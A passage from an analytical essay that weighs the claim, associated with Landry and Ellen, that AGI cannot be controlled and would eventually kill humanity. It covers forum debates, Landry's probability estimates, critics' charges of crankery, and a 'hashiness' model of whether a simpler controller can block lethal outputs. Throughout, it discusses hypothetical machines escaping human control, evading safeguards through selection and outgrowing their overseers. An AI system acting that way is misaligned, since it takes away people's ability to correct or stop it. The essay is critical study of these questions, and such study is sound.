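Rutt also suggested keeping people in the design process and refusing to let machines automate their own supply chains, so that somebody could always turn them off. Landry thought this would work for a while. Every barrier eventually leaks, he said, and each leak makes the machines slightly better at persisting, so their advantage only grows. But people can sometimes undo a mistake, as governments did when they removed lead from petrol after decades of use. Landry's best answer is that a company that puts people back into its factories may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and an army may face the same pressure. Rutt found this part of the case persuasive and expected military rivalry to be especially hard to stop.

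### Space, symbiosis and sacred cows

The longest debate under *The Control Problem* is between Ellen and the LessWrong commenter Mitchell Porter. Porter valued the attention to machines' physical needs but did not think Ellen had shown extinction to be logically necessary, since machines could, for example, settle elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. Even if some machines left, others would stay, and those would be the ones that mattered. In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, another post in the series, Petillo connects the hope that AI will leave with a picture of AGI as a single clever robot. Ellen's reply works well against that picture, but less well if something can enforce a rule on all the machines.

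Porter also raised symbiosis, in which very different organisms have evolved to depend on each other. Ellen answered that such partnerships last because each side gains, and that people would have nothing to offer machines that could do everything better. If he is right, evolution alone is unlikely to produce a partnership. But people don't need to be useful to an AI that values them for their own sake, so the argument still depends on whether such values can last.

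Porter thought they might. He asked why parents can toilet-train a child if nobody can teach a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen said children evolved to heed adults because they depended on them, whereas a self-sufficient AGI would not depend on people. Porter replied that alignment researchers hope to design into AI the tendency to heed others that evolution gave children, and that a superhuman AI might be so reliable that no failure would be expected even over geological time. Ellen agreed that this was the researchers' aim, but doubted any constraint would hold once the machinery was rewriting its own code and rebuilding its own hardware.

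Porter's other example was India, where most Hindus have refrained from eating cows for many centuries. Another commenter said the custom may have an economic purpose, because a poor family can let its cow graze on other people's land. Ellen argued that a few thousand years is too short a test, that cows and people need similar environments, and that machines would have to show restraint almost without exception. Her first point is sound, because four thousand years is only about 160 human generations, and in the worked example above, the variant would grow from one system to only about five over that many generations. The custom shows that a powerful species can forgo a useful resource for a long time, but not that it could do so indefinitely.

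Porter concluded that Ellen had described a plausible scenario and perhaps a practical obstacle, which would be a reason to call building AI unwise. Ellen replied that a problem that can't be solved in practice would be reason enough to restrict AI development. They disagree more about whether the outcome is logically necessary than about whether the danger deserves attention.

### Could an AI police its own parts?

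Another critic suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor with such good error correction that its copies would stay essentially uncorrupted until the end of the universe. This is realistic for exact copying, because a 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from a file, would miss a random corruption only about once in 10<sup>77</sup> times. Selection requires variation, so it could not act on copies that never vary.

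Ellen accepts that engineers can correct flipped bits very reliably, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the software doesn't constantly change. But an AGI would keep learning. A checksum can confirm that a file hasn't changed, but it can't show whether a newly learned behavior is safe. Designers might try to freeze an AI's goals and let only its knowledge change, but nobody yet knows how to separate the two reliably in a large neural network. Ellen's answer shows that perfect copying isn't enough to keep a learning system safe, but it doesn't show that every other safeguard would fail too.

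Petillo compares runaway parts to cancer, which the immune system usually suppresses but which sometimes kills its host. He leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse than a body. Whales have far more cells than people but don't get correspondingly more cancer, which is some encouragement. However, evolution strengthened their defences as the animals evolved to be larger, because cancer kills whales. The death of humanity would not kill a self-sufficient AGI, and Ellen expects selection to remove any safeguard that slowed the machines' growth to protect us.

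Petillo also asks whether small errors cancel out, like the random movements of molecules in a gas, or grow, as in the three-body problem, where tiny errors in the positions of three objects in space ruin long-range predictions of their orbits. But unpredictable systems can still be controlled. Engineers guide space probes to distant planets through the gravity of many bodies by repeatedly measuring their course and making small corrections. They need to correct errors faster than the errors grow, which is much easier than predicting the whole journey in advance.

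A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* raised a different objection. A villager who loves his neighbours and learns that he will become a werewolf at the next full moon would kill himself to protect them. An aligned AI that discovered it was bound to drift could likewise shut itself down. A defender of the theory replied that an AI might never be aligned in the first place, or might care about other things more. But Petillo's conclusion is supposed to hold whatever values the AI starts with, so the defender can't answer the objection by assuming different ones. The objection shows that extinction doesn't follow from drift alone, because the AI might notice in time. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants a lasting AGI, because such an AI would survive only until it recognised the danger.

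### Landry's dates and probabilities

Landry's time scales look inconsistent at first, but they mostly refer to different stages.

| Expected change | Time scale | Where stated |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over social power to machines | Two or three human generations | The Jim Rutt Show |
| Automation pushes people out of essential work | About a century | The Jim Rutt Show |
| Selection among machine parts destroys ecosystems | Under 500 years | *The Control Problem* |
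| Toxicity very probably disables all cellular life | Within 1,000 years | The Jim Rutt Show |

Ellen argues that machines would evolve faster than animals because they can reuse existing software, copy code quickly, and replace hardware in days or months. These are good reasons to expect speed, but they aren't enough to derive a figure of 500 years, which would require estimates of how large the variants' advantage is and how many variants controllers miss.

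Landry also asked Rutt whether the risk over the next millennium could be anything less than 99.99%. Before Landry set out his argument in the interview, Rutt had quoted estimates of the danger from AGI, including 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 5 to 10% from the median machine-learning researcher, and at least 90% from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Landry said these people were considering human competition and instrumental convergence but not his additional argument.

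Even a modest yearly risk can look overwhelming over a long period. A constant risk of about 0.92% a year adds up to 99.99% over a thousand years, but only about 60% over the first century. If the yearly risk started at that level but halved every fifty years as safeguards improved, the total over a thousand years would be about 49%. Landry's figure therefore requires the danger to stay high for centuries, and he gave Rutt no calculation showing that it would.

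## The attempt at a mathematical proof and the dispute over rigour

Landry's certainty comes from an argument he considers rigorous but few people have managed to read. Ellen was one of the first in AI safety to try. He says he came across it as a draft by someone little known in the field. He disliked the ambiguous prose and the author's confidence, and he couldn't see what anyone could do if the conclusion was right. But some of the points stuck with him, and a mutual contact, who also had doubts, encouraged him to summarise them for LessWrong.

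About five months after Ellen first read the draft, Landry called him and said the conversation would help him deal with common objections. Ellen answered that he first had to find out whether the arguments made sense. Over three hours, he came to understand some of Landry's answers, but others sounded to him like strings of terms that only defined each other. He kept checking, and eventually decided that Landry's method was sensible and had seemed odd only because it was unfamiliar. He has since described himself as the bridge-builder and Landry as the theorist. He posted restatements on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum but found the argument hard to condense. He tried seven summaries, and each needed long one-to-one explanations before even a few patient readers could follow it.

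Ellen was sceptical at first, which makes him a better witness than someone who liked the conclusion from the start. But months of study can make almost any system feel natural, whether or not it is true. A better test is whether people can check the argument without months of study, and much of his dispute with other researchers was about this.

### Galois theory and the charge of crankery

In one essay, Landry compares his argument to Galois theory, a branch of algebra that Évariste Galois developed around 1830. The theory explains why no formula that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Galois assigned each equation a group, the set of rearrangements of its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them. A formula exists only if the group breaks down, stage by stage, into pieces in which the order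 of carrying out the rearrangements doesn't matter. For x<sup>5</sup> − x − 1 = 0, the group contains all 120 rearrangements of the five solutions and doesn't break down in this way, so no such formula gives its solutions.

In Landry's version, engineering is the limited set of tools and safe AGI is the equation they can't solve. But anyone can calculate the real solution of the original equation, about 1.1673, to as many decimal places as they like. This weakens the analogy, because Galois ruled out one kind of exact formula, while Landry also needs to rule out good approximations.

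Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, followed Ellen's links to the essay. He said he would welcome such an impossibility result, but that the essay kept alluding to limits without stating them or explaining how Landry had become sure of them. The essay lists physics, mathematics and computer science as the immanent, omniscient and transcendent parts of engineering, and Christiano could not work out what such a triple was. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* later quoted his verdict that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

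That verdict is a guess about other people's opinions, and Christiano made it after what he called a light reading, so it doesn't refute Landry's argument. His specific objections are stronger. Landry argued that nobody can predict all the complicated ways an AI will change its surroundings, and Christiano replied that this is equally true of having a child. Ellen answered that a child needs the same conditions as other people, whereas machines need conditions that would kill people. This is a real difference, but it comes from the argument about machines' physical needs, and unpredictability alone doesn't distinguish an AI from a child.

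Christiano also objected to the claim that people can know with 100% certainty that safe AGI is 100% impossible. He thought that claiming such certainty would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion machines. Landry replied that the conservation of energy rules those machines out, and that conservation rests on the same symmetry as logic, so nobody can doubt one without doubting the other. In support, he claimed that every permitted step in a proof has an inverse that is also permitted. This is false, because mathematicians often use steps that can't be reversed. For example, if x = 2, then x<sup>2</sup> = 4, but if x<sup>2</sup> = 4, x could also be −2.

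Landry added that he had chosen the provocative wording to identify readers who cared more about social signals than about reasoning. The wording probably also drove away some readers who could have checked the reasoning, since mathematicians learn to distrust claims of certainty made without a proof.

Ellen argued that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who builds AGI or lends the effort credibility. This is a reasonable rule for a dangerous technology, but failing to prove that AGI is safe would not prove that it cannot be safe. He also suggested that impossibility should be much easier to prove, because it requires ruling out only one final state of the world, the one in which humans continue to exist. But humans could survive in an enormous number of states, and the proof would have to rule out all of them.

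### "Proof" and "formal reasoning"

Another critic on the forums put the chance that Landry's writing was crankery at 90% or more. This critic had looked through a 134-page version of *An Immanent Metaphysics* but could not make sense of it, and noted that the 517-page full book uses "proof", "theorem", "axiom" and "conjugate" in non-standard ways. The critic found about fifty pages of Landry's articles reasonably coherent, but thought they were oddly worded, far too confident and misused words such as "entropy". The critic mainly argued that anyone who claims to have shown something scientifically has to explain it in a clear and standard way, because otherwise they can dismiss every objection as a misunderstanding.

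The critic gave no example of the misuse of "entropy", so that complaint is hard to assess. Physicists often use familiar words in new senses, which is not a mistake in itself. It causes trouble when an author redefines a word and then draws conclusions that depend on the old meaning, as Landry did when he applied his incommensuration theorem to Gödel's work.

Ellen accepted part of this. He said that he and Landry had replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning", and that he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof. He agreed that insisting researchers learn Landry's whole system first would be a red flag. However, Landry's essay refers to "our proof", and the change of wording has not changed his confidence. If the argument is not yet a proof, he needs another reason for being 100% sure.

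Ellen also pointed out that engineers who verify software and analytic philosophers prove things in notations most mathematicians don't use. But the engineers' notations have exact rules, and a computer can check every step. Landry could use one of them without adopting any of the conventions he dislikes. Critics could then dispute only his definitions and premises.

When asked why there was no public proof, Ellen said the main obstacle was rewriting it in language that AI safety researchers would understand. A grant investigator had also warned him that few of them would read it fairly, because they wouldn't want to believe the conclusion. Biased readers are a real problem, but they are also a reason to publish, because even a hostile reader has to identify a false premise or a bad step, and everyone else can then check the criticism.

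Both men compared their situation to Gödel's, whose methods were unfamiliar and difficult. But John von Neumann understood Gödel's first result when he heard about it at a conference in 1930, and derived an important consequence within weeks. New ideas do need patient readers, but Gödel gave his readers a definite result to study, and he published the full proof in 1931.

One researcher among the critics had debated Landry's work with him and Ellen in a shared document and remained unconvinced. Ellen complained, fairly, that this researcher later endorsed the word "crank" without giving reasons. Some forum members also cited Ellen's confident defence of arguments like Landry's as a reason not to support AI Safety Camp, a research programme he helped run.

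### Does Sandberg's involvement count as evidence?

Ellen asked why Anders Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. Sandberg is a Swedish researcher who studied risks to humanity's future at Oxford for many years, and he had written with Landry before. Ellen also mentioned that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $170,000 for Landry's formal work.

A respected collaborator's involvement is some evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that Sandberg would join half of the projects based on sound arguments and a tenth of those based on unsound ones. Someone who began with a 10% chance that Landry's argument was sound should raise it to about 36%. But Ellen says he and Landry had talked individually with dozens of people in AI safety, most of whom were sceptical. If someone approaches enough researchers, one of them may well take an interest even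 in a bad argument, so the real increase should be smaller.

Sandberg's involvement is a good reason to think that the question deserves work, but a much weaker reason to accept Landry's answer, since researchers often work on a question because they don't know the answer. In the summary that Ellen quotes in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), Sandberg calls uncontrollability a "thesis", without saying that it is true, and says that analysing it better requires a simple model.

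### The hashiness model

The model came out of five conversations between Landry and Sandberg. Ellen says conveying it clearly took eight hours, and he asks newcomers not to look for flaws until they understand it. He admits that he can't give them good evidence in advance that the effort will be worthwhile.

In Sandberg's summary, families of binary functions represent the AGI and the system that is supposed to align it. A binary function takes a string of zeros and ones and returns another. Its circuit complexity is the smallest number of simple logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) that can compute it. Its "hashiness" is how thoroughly it mixes its inputs. The name comes from hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of almost any size into 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits.

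The controller needs a predicate, a yes-or-no test that identifies which outputs to allow. Ellen asks how many possible sequences of outputs would eventually kill people, and how thoroughly these are mixed with the harmless ones. He assumes that a controller inside the AGI or connected to it must be simpler than the AGI, and asks whether such a controller could tell the lethal sequences from the harmless ones. If it couldn't do so well enough to keep people alive, the AGI would be uncontainable in his sense.

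He expects the problem to get worse as AI improves, because the number of possible interactions between parts grows faster than the number of parts. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form just over four times as many. But a controller can ignore most of these interactions if danger has a simple sign, as a fuse does by responding only to the current through it.

### Twenty bits

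Suppose an AGI acts by sending 20 bits to the outside world, so it has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible outputs. If every output that starts with 1 is lethal and every other output is safe, the controller only has to check the first bit. This check works however complicated the AGI is, even if it mixes its inputs as thoroughly as SHA-256, because the controller can block an output without predicting it.

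Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each output is lethal. A full table of the results takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each output. A circuit could compute the same results, but it also takes bits to describe. In a circuit of up to 30,000 gates, each gate needs 2 bits for its type and 15 for each of its two inputs. That makes 32 bits per gate, or at most about 960,000 bits for the whole circuit. There are therefore at most about 2<sup>960,000</sup> such circuits, but 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible tables, so fewer than one table in 2<sup>88,000</sup> has a circuit that small. For nearly all the others, a description of the circuit is almost as long as the table.

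Each extra bit of output doubles the size of the table, and at 300 bits it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) proves that a neural network can compute any yes-or-no rule on B bits with a number of parameters proportional to 2<sup>B</sup>. So a suitable network always exists, but it quickly becomes too large to build as B grows.

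Approximation doesn't help much either. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), a much simpler substitute for a random rule will typically agree with it on only about half of the inputs, which is no better than guessing. Landry's refusal to settle for approximate knowledge would be justified for such a rule. To apply this result to AGI, though, he would have to show that danger in the real world is distributed in a similarly random way.

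Everyday life suggests that, in many areas, lethal actions aren't scattered at random among harmless ones. If they were, people couldn't cook dinner or build a house without a serious risk of disaster. Similar actions usually have similar effects, so people can learn from experience. Landry could reply that an AGI would do things nobody has tried, where experience is a poor guide. That worry is reasonable, but it is a claim about chemistry, ecology and technology, and counting circuits can't establish it.

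### A short list of safe outputs

Even if dangerous outputs are scattered at random, the controller doesn't have to classify every output. Suppose engineers know that a thousand specific outputs are safe. A list of them takes only 20,000 bits, about 2% of the full table. The controller can allow those and block everything else, including more than half a million other safe outputs. The AGI becomes less useful, but it can still choose among a thousand safe actions.

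The engineers would first have to find those thousand outputs, which is difficult if a wrong guess kills everyone. They could start with actions that people have already taken many times without harm. Ellen's better reply is that he is concerned with sequences of outputs over a long time. A thousand actions can form 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences of ten, and actions that are harmless individually may be lethal together. For example, one factory's waste may do little damage, but waste from ten thousand factories may poison a river.

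The standard way to deal with sequences in control engineering is to define a set of safe conditions, such as a range of pollution levels, and allow an action only if it keeps the system within that set. Every sequence of permitted actions is then safe, however long, so nobody has to examine the sequences one by one. But the method depends on knowing which conditions matter and measuring them accurately. Ellen thinks machines would affect too many conditions for any controller to track. If he is right, the list of safe actions might be too short to be useful, or might not exist. The hashiness model makes this concern precise, but someone would still have to measure how the physical world behaves.

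### What came of the project

The critic who put the chance of crankery so high didn't expect it from a paper by Landry and Sandberg. After reading the research proposal, the critic predicted that the two would prove something roughly like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 result that the simplest of the best possible controllers for a system must in some sense be a model of it. The critic thought such a proof would be only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong. The random table illustrates the problem, since its conclusion is secure only if danger has no pattern at all.

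In November 2024 Ellen invited people to join a project to write the mathematics. He said that Landry had already formalised his reasoning, using computer programs and precise analytical language, but acknowledged that nobody had yet proved uncontainability from sound premises in mathematical notation. *AI Safety Camp 10*, the programme's list of projects for 2025, nevertheless told applicants that the model "represents elegantly why 'AGI' would be uncontainable". Ellen planned to have at least one paper in draft by April 2025, setting out the premises, a formal version of the model and any proof by contradiction. He hoped to extend the model afterwards to the claim that machines would drive organic life to extinction.

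Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu joined the team, with Ellen as project lead, Sandberg as research lead and Landry as supervisor. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, a summary of the session's results, calls their work a "first, exploratory step" and reports no theorem or paper. No paper by Landry, Sandberg or Ellen proving the result appears to have followed, and the critic's forecast remains untested. In April 2026 Ellen's LessWrong profile still directed readers to his 2023 essay *The Control Problem* for an explanation of why AGI could not be controlled.

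In its summary, the team asks how quickly the resources needed for control grow as the important features of an agent change. The team leaves open whether they grow in proportion, exponentially or in sudden jumps, and whether there is any theoretical basis for controlling agents. These are good questions, and they are close to Petillo's comparison of the two exponents. If the resources grow only in proportion, engineers may be able to keep up.
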